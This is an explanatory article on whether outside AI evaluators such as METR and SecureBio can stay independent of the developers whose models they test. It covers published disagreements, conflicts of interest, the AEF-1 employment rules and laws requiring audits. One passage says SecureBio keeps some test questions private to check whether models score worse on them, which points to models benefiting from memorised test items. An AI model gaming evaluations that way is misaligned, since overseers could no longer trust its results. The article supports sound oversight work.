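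Published disagreement with the developer is the best sign that a reviewer had editorial freedom. When Anthropic planned to revise its argument about automated research, METR (2026) published one review of the original version and another that accounted for the expected changes, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only one review, its criticism of the original evidence might have disappeared once Anthropic corrected the text.

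Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If a system card summarizes an outside evaluation but the evaluator has published nothing, a reader has only the developer's account of what the evaluator thought. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares.

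### Can an evaluator that needs the company be independent?

Critics argue that good rules can't make up for dependence on developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. Of the 15 model reports METR lists, it produced 12 in partnership with developers, which shows how much it relies on them. The other three cover models whose weights anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

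Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to the industry through donors, charities and people who move between organizations. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* criticizes AEF-1 itself. In his reading, its employment rules miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during an evaluation and also worries about losing future access if the report is unfavorable. Disclosing past payments would not address either pressure.

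These concerns have already come up in practice. NPR reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The press releases did not mention the potential conflict of interest. That same month, the forum stated in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

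METR has disclosed conflicts of interest of its own. It has worked from a research center that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It also acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it needs access to their unreleased models.

Defenders reply that independence is of little use without expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the people who understand these systems will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Charnock and colleagues also think excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical. They prefer disclosure, staff rotation and waiting periods, such as the one-year rule that stops certain senior US bank examiners from taking paid work at banks they have supervised. Rotation means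 that new evaluators have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and strict employment rules make recruitment harder.

Evaluators with private access have also found problems that no one could have found from public documents. METR criticized Anthropic's monitoring and staff survey, and SecureBio reported missing refusals in a test version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Each published its criticism despite having a reason to keep the developer happy.

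An evaluator that depends on the developer for future access has little reason to invent a fault, so its published criticism is usually credible. Its praise deserves more caution unless it describes its access and controlled the final text. Criticism that is never published remains a problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that contract terms are generally undisclosed, so anyone judging independence must rely on visible signs.

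Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Two existing sets of rules partly do this, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework without finding out whether its biology tests were any good.
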